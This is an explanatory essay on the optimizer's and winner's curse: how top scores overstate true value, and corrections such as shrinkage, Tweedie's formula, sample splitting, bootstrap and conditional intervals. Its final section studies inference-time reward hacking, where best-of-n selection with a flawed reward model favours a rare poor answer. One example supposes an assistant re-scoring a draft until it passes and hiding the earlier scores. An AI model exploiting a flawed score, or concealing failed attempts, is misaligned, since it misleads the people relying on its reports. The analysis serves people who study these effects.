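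In Yudkowsky's example, a chooser picks from five good actions and five bad ones, and the highest estimate usually belongs to a bad action because the bad actions' estimates are very noisy. The ten true values have an average of −$5 and a standard deviation of $15. If the prior has the same average and standard deviation, a noisy estimate of $99 shrinks to about −$3, while a precise estimate of $12 stays close to $12. After shrinkage, the chooser would almost always take a good action, even without knowing that the noisy actions were the bad ones.

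Shrinking would also help the publisher with one careful reader and one hasty reader. If the publisher keeps the 10% of drafts with the highest posterior means, their true values average 62.8, compared with 58.6 for the highest raw scores and 61.8 for the top tenth of each pile. About 86% of the kept drafts then come from the careful reader's pile, whereas selecting by raw score took 86% from the hasty reader's, so an author whose draft went to the hasty reader might reasonably object.

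### Why the disappointment disappears

Smith and Winkler proved that if the prior and the noise model are right, choosing the option with the highest posterior mean given all the scores leaves no expected disappointment.

1. Once the chooser has the scores, k and M_k are fixed, and only the true values remain uncertain.
2. By the definition of a posterior mean, the average true value of option k given those scores is M_k.
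3. The expected value of M_k − μ_k is therefore zero for every possible set of scores, so it is also zero on average over all of them.

*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* adds a short argument that choosing the option k with the highest posterior mean, M_k, is also the best available choice. Any other rule that uses the same scores picks some option j, whose expected true value given the scores is M_j, which cannot exceed M_k. Since the other rule can't do better for any set of scores, it can't do better on average. Neither argument requires normal distributions or independent errors.

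A reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objected that the adjustment only produces new estimates, so the chooser may "face the same problem all over again". If the highest of several unbiased scores is too high, why isn't the highest posterior mean also too high?

"Unbiased" can mean two things. Drafts with a true value of 70 receive scores that average 70, so the scores are unbiased for a given true value. The posterior means of those drafts average 60, so they are biased in this sense. But if the editor collects all the drafts that scored 70, their true values average 60, which is also their posterior mean. The posterior mean is therefore unbiased for a given score, while a raw score of 70 is 10 points too high on average.

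The editor knows the scores but not the true values when choosing, so the second kind of unbiasedness matters here. The proof of the optimizer's curse relied on the first kind, which posterior means lack.

The same symmetry appears in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (van Zwet and Cator, 2020), which discusses medical studies that attract attention because their results are statistically significant. Van Zwet and Cator argue that shrinkage is necessary to *reduce* bias when people focus on striking results, whereas statisticians often defend it as a way to reduce variance by accepting some bias. In the paper's normal model, as the threshold for attention rises, the raw estimates exaggerate effect sizes more, while the bias in the shrunken estimates disappears.

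*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* describes a puzzling consequence of the proof. If the prior is very wide, r is close to 1 and the posterior means are almost the same as the scores. How can one method be free of disappointment when the other isn't?

The guarantee applies only if the true values are as spread out as the prior assumes. If the drafts had a spread of 100 and the judge a noise of 10, the top score of four would be only about 1 point too high, and a little shrinkage would remove that. An editor who used the same wide prior for drafts with a real spread of 10 would still overestimate the winner by about 7 points.

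### Learning the prior from the options

Smith and Winkler's solution requires probability distributions, and Ben-Haim asks where the chooser is supposed to get them. One answer is *empirical Bayes*, which estimates the prior from the scores themselves. The variance of the scores is s² + e², so a chooser who knows the noise variance e² can subtract it from the observed variance to estimate the prior variance s². The average score serves as the prior mean.

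A comment under *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* gives a good test case with ten boxes of gold coins. One box has an exact label of 50. Each of the other nine labels is off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die, and they read 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. The commenter had put 45 coins in each of these nine boxes, so anyone who picks the one marked 60 gets 5 fewer coins than the exactly labeled box holds.

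The nine labels average 48.6 and have a variance of 71.5. The dice account for 66.5 of that variance, which leaves 5 for real differences between the boxes, so the estimated reliability is 0.07. The label of 60 shrinks to 49.4, and the chooser correctly takes the exact box.

This success was partly luck, because nine labels are too few to estimate the spread well. The James–Stein estimator, a formula of the same kind, shrinks less when there are few options. It would reduce the 60 to only 52, and the chooser would pick the wrong box.

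Four drafts give even less information. In the editor's example, the judge's errors alone have a variance of 100, and in about a third of batches the variance of the four scores will be below that. The estimated spread in quality is then zero, and the editor would conclude that all four drafts were equally good. Scores the same judge gave to earlier batches from the same model would provide a much more reliable prior.

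A *hierarchical* prior lets the chooser use both past experience and the current batch. Suppose that drafts average 50 overall, but some topics suit the model better than others. Half of the variance in true values is between batches, and half is between drafts in the same batch. A high score for the other drafts is then evidence that the topic is an easy one. Senn (2008), in *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s*, derived the formula for this two-level model, with the example of testing several similar drugs from one chemical class. For a draft that scores 72, it gives:

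| Average score of the other three drafts | Expected true value of the draft that scored 72 |
|---|---|
| 40 | 56.6 |
| 50 | 59.4 |
| 60 | 62.3 |

With the simpler prior, the answer was 61 regardless of what the other drafts scored. Now the editor first revises the expected average for the batch, then shrinks the score of 72 toward that average.

Gelman, Rogard and Lu also used hierarchical Bayes in their 2007 paper on multilevel decision trees. In *The optimizer's curse*, Gelman says that Smith and Winkler considered one choice among many options with different levels of uncertainty, whereas his own paper considered many choices between two options. A hospital choosing between two treatments for each of a hundred types of patient could use all hundred comparisons to estimate how much treatments usually differ. It could learn very little about this from only two estimates.

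Their paper also examined the parametric bootstrap. In this method, the analyst simulates new data from a fitted model, measures how much the usual estimate overstates the plan's value in the simulations, and subtracts that amount from the original estimate.

### Tweedie's formula

The methods above assume that true values follow a normal distribution. With enough scores, the chooser can drop that assumption. Bradley Efron showed how in *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011), using a result that Herbert Robbins first reported in 1956.

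Let f(V) be the density of the scores across all the options. If the errors are normal with a known noise of e, the slope of this density is:

f′(V) = −f(V) · (V − E[μ | V])/e²

This holds because the slope of each normal error curve at V is its height times −(V − μ)/e², and averaging over the true values that could have produced V replaces μ with the posterior mean. Rearranging gives Tweedie's formula:

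E[μ | V] = V + e² · (d/dV) log f(V)

The prior no longer appears in the formula, and the correction depends only on the noise and on how steeply the density of scores rises or falls at V. High scores usually lie where the density is falling, so the correction lowers them. If the scores are normally distributed, the formula reduces to m + r(V − m).

Efron's main example has 5,000 options with a noise of 1. Their true values follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, so very good options are more common than under a normal distribution. At high scores, the logarithm of the scores' density has a slope of about −1, so the right correction subtracts about 1 from any high score. A score of 7 implies a true value of about 6. Normal shrinkage with the same mean and spread would give 4, which is far too low for the best options.

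To estimate the slope, a statistician sorts the scores into narrow bins, counts the scores in each, and fits a smooth curve to the logarithms of the counts. García Rasines goes through these steps in the lecture notes *Selective Inference*. Geneticists apply the same method to the estimated effects of variants across the genome. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner’s Curse* calls it amazing that the formula needs no knowledge of the prior. But the formula does need many scores. Four drafts are too few to estimate how steeply a density falls, so an editor would have to estimate the curve from an archive of past scores.

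Efron's method can also replace part of a hierarchical prior. Hayashi (2025) notes that the results depend significantly on the choice of prior and of the prior on that prior. For large data sets, Hayashi uses Efron's correction to avoid having to choose the upper-level prior.

### Does a Bayesian also need to adjust for selection?

None of these formulas includes a term for having chosen the highest score. The statistician Philip Dawid pointed out in 1994 that this looks odd. Classical statisticians insist on correcting an option's score if the option was picked because of that score. A Bayesian's posterior is already based on all the data, so it is the same whether the option was picked because it was a prior favorite or because it scored highest. With a very wide prior, the Bayesian will report almost exactly the uncorrected score that classical statisticians reject.

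Senn simulated 1,000 sets of ten treatments, with scores that had a reliability of 0.2. He picked a treatment at random in half of the sets and the one with the highest score in the other half. The winners had higher scores and higher true values than the random picks, but the relationship between score and true value was the same. Each extra point of score went with 0.19 extra points of true value for the random picks and 0.20 for the winners, a difference due to chance.

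This match depends on being sure of the prior, which is a strong assumption. *Dawid's Selection Paradox* (Senn, 2013) compares such certainty to having already seen the true values of thousands of treatments, so that nine more noisy results add nothing. Senn's post *A Paradox of Prior Probabilities* (2012) says that priors that are vague about one option can be "infinitely informative about themselves". An editor who is less certain can use the two-level prior, which lets the other drafts' scores affect the answer. Once the editor has accounted for those scores, knowing that a draft scored highest still adds no information.

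The answer changes if all the scores belong to one option. Senn imagines taking 200 measurements of a single treatment, splitting them at random into ten groups and reporting only the highest group average. Even a Bayesian has to allow for the selection here. The same is true for someone who asks four judges to score one draft and reports only the highest score.

García Rasines explains the distinction using work by Daniel Yekutieli. Suppose a university admits only students who score above a certain mark. It can use the ordinary posterior to estimate each admitted student's ability. But if it uses the admitted students' marks to estimate the average ability at their old school, it has to adjust for the school's weaker results, which are missing.

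The size of the adjustment can be large. Suppose an assistant sends the editor a draft with a score of 62, and the editor knows that the assistant forwards only scores above 60. The assistant might have worked in either of two ways:

- The assistant scored a new draft each time until one passed. The expected true value is then 56, the ordinary posterior mean.
- The assistant took one draft and had the judge score it again and again until it passed, without mentioning the earlier scores. The expected true value is then about 47.

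With new drafts, passing is evidence of quality because better drafts pass more often, and this exactly offsets the correction for the missing low scores. With repeated scoring, every draft passes eventually, so passing is not evidence of quality. A good draft would also usually have passed by more than 2 points, so the estimate falls below the average of 50. To get the posterior for repeated scoring, the editor divides the ordinary posterior density at each μ by the probability that a draft of that true value would pass on one attempt, then rescales the result.

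*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, by Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues at Meta (2025), restates the favorable case as a theorem. If each option comes with its own true value and score, and selection depends only on the scores, selection does not change the posterior. It changes how often each score appears, but not the distribution of true values among options with a given score. The researchers explain that a company that tests many different product changes and launches the successful ones needs no extra adjustment, but a company that tests one change repeatedly and looks only at the successful tests does.

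Choosing the best of four separate drafts falls under the theorem, so Dawid's Bayesian is right about the editor's problem. But the classical statistician's worry still applies, because all the correction now has to come from the prior. García Rasines points out that a very wide prior, which people often use to express ignorance, amounts to a belief that true values are probably too extreme for selection to matter. In a comment quoted under Senn's post, Dawid warned that selection can make the results far more sensitive to the choice of prior, and that a convenient standard prior may lead to conclusions "you simply should not believe".

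### Hybrid shrinkage

Mudd and colleagues designed their own method for cases where the prior is doubtful. Ordinary shrinkage assumes one spread, s, for all the options. Their *hybrid shrinkage* gives each option i its own multiplier, λ_i, so that the variance of its prior is λ_i s². The reliability of its score becomes:

r_i = λ_i s²/(λ_i s² + e_i²)

The multipliers also have a prior, and each option's score helps determine its multiplier. A score far from the prior mean is evidence that the option may be unusual, which raises λ_i and reduces the shrinkage. If a draft scored 100, the editor's usual formula would shrink that to 75. A multiplier of 4 would raise the reliability from 0.5 to 0.8, and the draft's expected true value would be 90. Fixing each multiplier at its most probable value keeps the calculation simple enough for a company that runs many experiments.

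This flexibility makes the estimates worse if the simple prior was right, because a score of 100 might just be a large error. In simulations where the simple prior was correct, ordinary shrinkage worked best. Hybrid shrinkage worked better when the researchers gave the prior the wrong mean, made extreme true values more common, or selected partly on a second, related outcome that the analysis ignored. It also beat the unadjusted estimates in every setting they tried.

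The researchers then compared the estimates from 167 real experiments with the results of replications. Ordinary shrinkage reduced the average absolute error of the unadjusted estimates by 12%, and hybrid shrinkage by 21%. Shrinkage made little difference to the uncertainty intervals, however. The unadjusted 90% intervals already had 92% coverage, so these experiments were probably not a severe case of the winner's curse.

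## How well corrections work and where they fail

Shrinkage uses all the data but needs a prior. The other common corrections don't need one, but with them the chooser gives up data or precision, or sometimes misses a better option.

### Scoring the winner again

The simplest alternative is to score the chosen option again and use only the new score. The error in the new score did not affect the choice, so it averages zero. Averaging the old and new scores would keep half of the overstatement.

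Scoring the winner again also helps only if the judge's error is different the second time. A judge that favors long drafts will favor the same long draft again, and a program that always gives the same text the same score will add no information.

Researchers often can't collect more data after an experiment ends, but they can use *sample splitting*, which means choosing the winner with one half of the data and estimating its value with the other. Suppose the judge reads each of the four drafts twice. Each reading has a noise of 14.1 points, so the average of the two has the usual noise of 10. The chosen draft is worth 57.3 on average if the editor uses both readings to choose, but 55.9 if the editor chooses by the first and saves the second to estimate the winner's value. That estimate is unbiased but has a noise of 14.1.

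If the editor can decide how to use the eight readings, it is better to have the judge read each draft once and then read the winner four more times. The chosen draft is still worth 55.9, but the noise in its estimate falls to 7.1.

*Infer-and-widen, or not?* (Perry, Xu and colleagues, 2024) explains how splitting can work even with one score per option. In *data thinning*, the editor draws a random number with the same spread as the score's noise, adds it to the score to make one version and subtracts it to make another. If the errors are normal, the two versions have independent errors with a noise of 14.1, just like two separate readings. The editor has to know the judge's noise to draw the random number.

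### Cross-fitting

*Cross-fitting* uses both halves of the data for both jobs:

1. Choose an option with the first half and estimate its value with the second.
2. Choose an option with the second half and estimate its value with the first.
3. Average the two estimates.

With two readings per draft, this estimate averages 55.9, which is the average worth of the drafts that single readings pick. But an editor who publishes the draft with the best average over both readings gets one worth 57.3 on average, so the estimate is 1.3 points too low. This bias disappears if all the drafts are equally good, because then it doesn't matter which draft each reading picks.

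When options tie, the usual variance formula also makes cross-fitting look more precise than it is. A lucky error in one half of the data can make an option win in that half, and the same error raises that option's estimate if the other half picks it too. *Valuing Winners* shows that, for two tied options, the true variance is 1 + 1/π, or about 1.32, times what the formula gives. A nominal 95% interval would then contain the true value only about 91% of the time.

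### The bootstrap

The parametric bootstrap simulates new data from a fitted model, while the ordinary bootstrap draws new data from the real data. For example, if 50 readers have rated each of two drafts, the ordinary bootstrap draws new sets of ratings from the ones those readers gave.

1. For each draft, draw 50 ratings at random from its original 50, allowing repeats.
2. Pick the draft with the higher new average, and record how far that average exceeds the same draft's original average.
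3. Repeat this a few hundred times, average the differences, and subtract the result from the winner's original score.

The editor still chooses with all the data, so the choice is as good as before. But the bootstrap correction is too small when the options are close, because the artificial data are generated as if the gap between the original averages were real. If two drafts are equally good and their averages have normal errors with a standard deviation of 10, the top score is 5.6 points too high on average, and the correction removes only about 70% of that.

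Drawing fewer ratings each time makes the artificial data noisier and the correction larger. Berman, Zhang and Zhao found in their simulations that the correction could become too large, and they say there is no established theory for choosing how many ratings to draw. A confidence interval for the corrected score requires a second bootstrap around the first, which takes a lot of computing.

### Intervals that allow for winning

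*Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2023) instead works out which true values are compatible with the winner's score, given that it won. Suppose draft B scored 66, the runner-up scored 55, and the scoring noise is normal with a standard deviation of 10. B would not have won with a score below 55, so its score comes from a normal curve centred on its true value and cut off below 55. The corrected estimate is 63.5, the true value that makes 66 the median of the cut-off curve.

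This *conditional* method can give extreme estimates when the top two scores are close. If the runner-up scored 64, B won only narrowly. When a much worse draft wins, it usually wins narrowly, so the corrected estimate for B falls to 33, with a 95% interval from −119 to 81.

Andrews and colleagues therefore recommend a *hybrid* method for most purposes. It starts with a *simultaneous* interval, wide enough to contain the true values of all the options with high probability, such as 99.5%. It then applies the conditional method only to true values inside that range, using the remaining allowance for error. *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) explains that this works because no score is very far from its true value within the range, so the interval cannot become extremely wide.

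For the four drafts, with a noise of 10, the methods give these 95% intervals for B's true value:

| Method | Runner-up scored 55 | Runner-up scored 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 46 to 86 | 46 to 86 |
| Simultaneous | 41 to 91 | 41 to 91 |
| Conditional | 30 to 85 | −119 to 81 |
| Hybrid | 36 to 86 | 34 to 81 |
| Shrinkage with the correct prior | 44 to 72 | 44 to 72 |

With so few drafts, the hybrid interval is about as long as the simultaneous one, though it is shifted lower. Knowing the prior helps far more than using either method.

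Perry and colleagues criticize intervals centered on the inflated score, such as the simultaneous interval, because such intervals must be wide enough to make up for the bias. In simulations with 100 equally good options, even the narrowest possible interval of this kind was wider on average than the intervals from *data fission*, an alternative method. Both methods added artificial noise to the scores before picking the winner, which generally makes the choice worse.

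According to *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024), the hybrid method relies on normal errors whose variances and correlations are known or can be estimated. Its interval also never quite matches the uncorrected one when one option is far ahead, because the method has already used part of its allowed error rate.

The conditional method gives wider intervals than the hybrid method but a stronger guarantee. Its intervals contain the true value 95% of the time among the cases in which a particular option wins, while the hybrid method guarantees this only on average over all possible winners. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (2026) gives the example of a clinical trial that drug A wins. Researchers who want to know how well drug A works need the stronger guarantee. If they want to know whether the winning treatment's effect has changed, whichever treatment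 it was, the weaker guarantee may be enough.

### Job training and neighborhoods

Andrews and colleagues tested their methods on JOBSTART, a trial of job training for high-school dropouts at 13 US sites in the 1980s. Twelve sites showed little effect, but at the thirteenth, in San Jose, participants earned over $6,500 more than the control group during the third and fourth years. The government then tried to copy the San Jose program at 12 new sites, where the estimated effect was a loss of $1,135.

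Choosing the top site from these 13 estimates looks like a textbook case of the winner's curse. In simulations based on the estimates, the winning site's score was too high about 85% of the time, and its 95% interval contained the true effect only about 80% of the time. Splitting the sample and choosing with half the data reduced the average effect of the chosen site by more than 25%.

But when the researchers applied the conditional and hybrid methods to the real results, the estimates for San Jose barely changed. The winner's curse alone therefore could not explain why the copies failed. The San Jose program had also done well in a separate trial, so it may have had local advantages, such as connections with employers, that the new sites lacked.

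The corrections made more difference when Andrews and colleagues used estimates of economic mobility to pick promising neighborhoods in 50 US metropolitan areas. The outcome was how many percentile points higher children's adult incomes would be than in the neighborhoods where families with housing vouchers already lived.

| Method | Average estimated gain | Average width of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
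| Uncorrected | 12.25 | 1.13 |
| Hybrid | 10.27 | 3.58 |
| Conditional | 8.19 | 21.46 |

The hybrid results still strongly supported moving. The conditional intervals were six times as wide, which is a large loss of precision for a guarantee that many decision-makers don't need.

### Which correction suits which goal

*Valuing Winners* compares these methods on seven measures. It calculates the average error, the mean squared error and the coverage (how often a 95% interval contains the true value) twice, once against the true value of the chosen option and once against the true value of the best option. The seventh measure is regret.

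The main simulations had two options and 20 to 100 people, with 20,000 repetitions of each setting. The researchers varied the effect size, *Cohen's d*, which is the gap between the two true averages divided by the standard deviation of individual outcomes. They also ran simulations based on Optimizely, a platform where companies test versions of their websites, with 5,700 visitors and 2 to 10 versions. About 82% of these versions had no effect, and typical effect sizes were only 0.04 to 0.08.

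| Goal | No difference (d = 0) | Small or moderate (0.2–0.5) | Large (0.8) | Optimizely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low bias, chosen option | Cross-fitting | Cross-fitting | No correction | Cross-fitting |
| Low bias, best option | Cross-fitting | Bootstrap | No correction | Cross-fitting or shrinkage |
| Low mean squared error | Shrinkage or bootstrap | Shrinkage or no correction | No correction | Shrinkage |
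| Correct coverage | Sample splitting | Hybrid or empirical likelihood | No correction | Empirical likelihood |
| Low regret | Any | No correction | No correction | No correction |

No correction is best in every case. When the options differ widely, the top score is hardly inflated, so a correction mostly adds noise. When the options are alike, cross-fitting removes the bias but has a larger mean squared error than the best alternatives, because each of its estimates uses only half the data. *Valuing Winners* is inconsistent about which method has the lowest mean squared error at exact ties, recommending shrinkage in its summary table but favoring the bootstrap in its conclusion.

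The researchers' own method, *empirical likelihood*, measures how much reweighting the observed outcomes would need to fit each possible value of the best option, and keeps the values that need little reweighting. It gave nearly correct coverage in most settings, though its theoretical guarantee is weaker when the options are almost but not exactly tied.

The uncorrected scores were best for choosing an option on the platform data, for every number of versions. Splitting the data makes wrong choices more common. With 100 people and an effect size of 0.2, the worse of two options wins 16% of the time if all the data count toward the choice, and 24% if only half do. A company can avoid this by using all the data to choose and correcting only the forecast. But a correction that makes the forecast noisier can make it harder to show that the winner beats an existing product, so the company might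 wrongly keep the old one.

### Learning a prior from four scores

In the Optimizely simulations, shrinkage with an estimated prior (empirical Bayes) had the lowest mean squared error when there were few versions, but the bootstrap overtook it as the number grew. The result with few versions is surprising because a prior is harder to estimate from them, but heavy shrinkage is often right on such a platform. If 82% of versions have no effect, 45% of tests with four versions contain no real differences.

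The method does worse when one option really is much better. For two equally good drafts and a noise of 10, it reduces the average overstatement from 5.6 points to 1.8. But if one draft scores 40 points higher than the other, the method lowers the winner's score by 2.5 points, although the average overstatement for a true gap of that size is only about 0.1 points.

With four drafts, the estimated spread depends heavily on chance. The true variance of the editor's scores is 200, but the variance estimated from four scores has a standard deviation of 163. The estimate will be below 39 in one batch in ten and above 417 in another one in ten. After the editor subtracts 100 for the judge's errors, these figures give reliabilities of 0 and 0.76, while the true value is 0.5. The editor would need about 200 scores to estimate the variance to within about 10%.

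One bad draft can change the answer for the best one. Suppose three drafts score 66, 55 and 50, and only the fourth draft's score varies:

| Fourth draft's score | Estimated reliability | Estimated value of the draft that scored 66 |
|---|---|---|
| 44 | 0 | 53.8 |
| 34 | 0.43 | 57.7 |
| 14 | 0.80 | 62.1 |

The correct prior gives an answer of 58 in every row, but the estimated prior gives a higher estimate of the winner's real quality because another draft was terrible.

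Having more options improves the correction only if the prior also has the right shape. Andrews and colleagues found that a normal prior fitted the neighborhood data imperfectly. In simulations based on those data, the Bayesian intervals contained the true value between 1% and just over 80% of the time, depending on the metropolitan area.

### When a second model repeats the mistake

All these methods assume that each option's score is right on average before selection. This is reasonable in a randomized test of a few options, where each score is the option's average result, but much less reasonable when a model predicts the results of options that hardly anyone has tried.

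*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) illustrates this with a treatment whose dose can be anything from 0 to 1. The benefit rises steadily from 0 to 100 as the dose increases to 0.99, then falls back to 0 at a dose of 1. An analyst with unlimited data on randomly chosen doses fits a straight line through zero. The line explains about 96% of the variation in benefit, so it seems very accurate. The analyst picks a dose of 1 because it has the highest predicted benefit, 99.5, but its true benefit is 0.

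Sample splitting and bootstrapping don't correct an error that comes from the shape of the model rather than from noise. If a line is the wrong shape for a dose-response relationship, fitting it to the other half of the data or to bootstrap samples gives the same line. The error affects so few of the past doses that the usual accuracy checks barely detect it, but giving a few patients the full dose would reveal it immediately.

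A more flexible model can fail in a similar way. Analysts usually *regularize* such models, pulling uncertain effects toward zero to keep the predictions stable. Bastani and colleagues describe a case in which almost all past refugees went to one city, so the data can't be used to separate a personal characteristic's general effect from its effect specific to that city. The regularized model splits the effect evenly between the two and wrongly predicts that some people would do better elsewhere. A second model, trained on separate data, makes the same prediction.

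They also built a realistic simulation of refugee resettlement, with 43 locations and 33,000 past cases, in which no way of assigning people could raise the overall employment rate. The models still predicted gains of around 60%, similar to the 22–75% that published studies had reported. This doesn't show that the published gains were false, and one of the original teams later estimated its gains with a method that doesn't rely on such predictions. But the problem may be widespread. Of 55 comparable papers in the journal *Management Science*, 53 evaluated decisions with the same model that had helped to choose them, or with one of the same type.

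The safer method, *inverse probability weighting*, uses only the real outcomes of people who happened to receive the treatment the new rule would have given them, with more weight on those who were less likely to receive it. The estimate is unbiased if the assignment probabilities are known and the test data were not used to choose the rule, but it can be very noisy. With 43 equally likely locations, only about 23 of 1,000 refugees would have gone where the new rule would send them.

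In *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025) propose choosing a rule for assigning treatments with its later test in mind. A model predicts the results of each treatment, and the analyst calculates which rules offer the best combinations of expected gain and expected statistical significance. The analyst then chooses one of these rules and tests it on separate data with inverse probability weighting.

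The rule most likely to pass stays close to how people assigned treatments before. It changes each person's probability of receiving a treatment, usually without making the assignment certain, and offers a small gain with high confidence. Increasing the expected gain beyond that point reduces the expected significance.

The method therefore gives up some possible improvement to get a result the analyst can verify. It also requires that every person have some chance of getting each treatment, and that the analyst know those chances. It suits a program that assigns thousands of people to treatments, but it has no obvious equivalent for an editor who picks one of four drafts.

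### Flaws in the correction itself

On Arbital, Yudkowsky similarly objects to shrinkage on the grounds that a very wide search will tend to find any large flaws in the prior and the noise estimates. The objection is sound, but how much it matters depends on how many options the chooser considers and how common the flaws are. Suppose the editor shrinks every score as if the judge's noise were 10, but for a random 1% of drafts the noise is really 100.

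| Drafts | Chance that a misjudged draft wins | Average true value of the chosen draft | Average if the noise were always 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2% | 57 | 57 |
| 100 | 30% | 63 | 68 |
| 1,000 | 96% | 52 | 73 |

With four drafts, the flaw lowers the editor's result by about 0.1 points on average, but with a thousand it removes most of the benefit of choosing. Yudkowsky was concerned with far wider searches than this, and a more cautious system would not necessarily escape the problem. Arbital suggests staying close to options that people have already approved, but warns that a search could also exploit a flaw in the definition of "close".

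A short list protects the editor only against rare flaws. If every batch of four included one draft that the judge was this bad at scoring, that draft would win about 45% of the time.

A short list doesn't help either if the prior is wrong for every draft. An editor who believes that drafts average 60, when they really average 50, will estimate each one 5 points too high, whether there are four drafts or a thousand. This error doesn't change the ranking, but the editor might replace an old article worth 60 with a new draft that scored 62 and has an expected true value of only 56.

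## Choosing among a few AI answers with a learned score

Reading every draft takes time, so AI developers often leave the scoring to a reward model. To train one, people or a stronger AI system compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers usually assume that an answer with score V₁ beats an answer with score V₂ with probability

1/(1 + e^−(V₁ − V₂))

This is the *Bradley–Terry model*. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding 100 to every score would fit the choices equally well. A reward model's scores therefore have no natural zero, and the amount by which a winner's score overstates its true value has no clear meaning until someone puts both on one scale. The true quality of the chosen answer is still meaningful, and most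 experiments report it.

### How far best-of-n moves from ordinary sampling

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, study best-of-n with a reward model. The language model writes n answers to the same prompt independently, and a program returns the one that the reward model scores highest. Selection leaves the language model unchanged but makes some of its answers more likely to reach the user. If every answer the model might give is ranked by score, from u = 0 at the bottom to u = 1 at the top, a single answer is equally likely to fall anywhere on this scale. The highest of n answers falls at u with density n·uⁿ⁻¹. With four answers, those at the very top are four times as likely to be returned as they would be with a single answer, and those in the middle are half as likely.

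Researchers summarize this change with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it is the average, over the answers that win, of the logarithm of the factor by which selection raised their probability. The average of log u for a winner is −1/n, so the distance is:

log n + (n − 1)(−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n

With natural logarithms, the formula gives 0.19 for two answers, 0.64 for four, 1.20 for eight and 1.84 for 16. Even 512 answers give only 5.24. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) credits Beirami and colleagues with proving that the formula is an upper bound in general. The true distance is smaller when the model often repeats the same answer.

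The distance, d, limits how much selection can increase the average scoring error. If the largest and smallest possible errors are 10 points apart, a standard inequality that Wahi uses limits the increase to 10√(d/2) points. That is 5.6 points for four answers and 9.6 for 16. The limit for 16 answers is almost useless, since the increase could never exceed 10 points anyway.

### A rare answer with the highest score

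The judge in the four-draft example made random errors, which favored no particular kind of draft. A reward model can also have a fixed flaw that makes it overrate the same kind of answer every time, such as long answers that look like careful reasoning. If such answers are rare, the developers may not notice the flaw, because their tests will include few of them.

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives an example in which a model has three possible answers to a prompt and an answer's quality is the probability that it is acceptable.

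| Answer | Chance of appearing | True quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Fair | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Poor | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The score is a weighted average of true quality and an irrelevant feature, and the poor answer has a lot of that feature. On a random sample of answers, the reward model would look excellent, because its scores have a correlation of 0.88 with true quality and it ranks 92% of pairs of different answers correctly.

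Gans applies the example to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce higher-scoring answers but penalizes it for moving too far from its original behavior. As the penalty approaches zero, the model comes to give the poor answer almost every time, and average quality falls from 0.743 to 0.4.

The same numbers also work for best-of-n:

- The poor answer wins whenever it appears, which has probability 1 − 0.98ⁿ.
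- The fair answer wins only if all n answers are fair, which has probability 0.49ⁿ.
- The good answer wins in all other cases, which have probability 0.98ⁿ − 0.49ⁿ.

The average quality of the chosen answer is therefore:

0.9(0.98ⁿ − 0.49ⁿ) + 0.6(0.49ⁿ) + 0.4(1 − 0.98ⁿ)

With four answers, the good one wins 86.5% of the time, the fair one 5.8% and the poor one 7.8%. The three terms are 0.778, 0.035 and 0.031, which add up to 0.844.

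| Answers (n) | Chance that the poor answer wins | Average winning score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 4% | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 8 | 15% | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| 16 | 28% | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.64 | 0.47 |

Quality peaks at four answers. A fifth would add 0.0088 by making an all-fair batch less likely, but would subtract 0.0092 by giving the poor answer another chance to appear. With 19 or more answers, the user would do better with one random answer. The average winning score rises throughout, so someone who watched only the scores would not notice that quality had dropped.

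### Why a handful protects only against rare flaws

Best-of-n can make an answer at most n times as likely as it was before. An answer that the model gives 2% of the time can therefore be chosen at most 8% of the time from a batch of four, however much the reward model overrates it. This limit gives much less protection when the overrated answer is common. The next table varies the share of poor answers in the same example and splits the rest equally between good and fair ones.

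| Share of poor answers | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 4 | n = 8 | n = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| 2% | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| 10% | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| 20% | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.41 |

If one answer in ten is poor, picking the highest-scoring of four answers is no better than taking the first. If one in five is poor, picking the higher-scoring of even two answers is slightly worse than taking the first.

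Wahi makes a similar point with two flawed scores for the same five possible answers. A single answer has an average quality of 0.31, and the most common answer, which appears half the time, is worthless. The first score ranks the answers correctly except for two poor ones, which together appear 4% of the time and get the highest scores. Picking the highest-scoring answer raises average quality to 0.62 with four answers and 0.68 with eight, but with 16 it drops to 0.63. The second score ranks the worthless common answer highest and the other four correctly. Average quality then falls to 0.18 with two answers and 0.05 with four.

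With four answers, the limit on distance is 0.64 in both cases, but quality doubles in one and falls almost to zero in the other. Wahi concludes that we can't judge how vulnerable a method is from distance alone, because the result depends on which answers the score overrates.

### The possible shapes of the curve

Khalaf and colleagues tried to classify the ways true quality can change as n grows. They ranked the possible answers by score and asked whether true quality rises or falls with the score at each end of the ranking.

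| True quality as n grows | Among the lowest scorers, quality | Among the highest scorers, quality |
|---|---|---|
| Rises throughout | rises with score | rises with score |
| Rises, then falls | rises with score | falls with score |
| Falls, then rises | falls with score | rises with score |
| Falls throughout | falls with score | falls with score |

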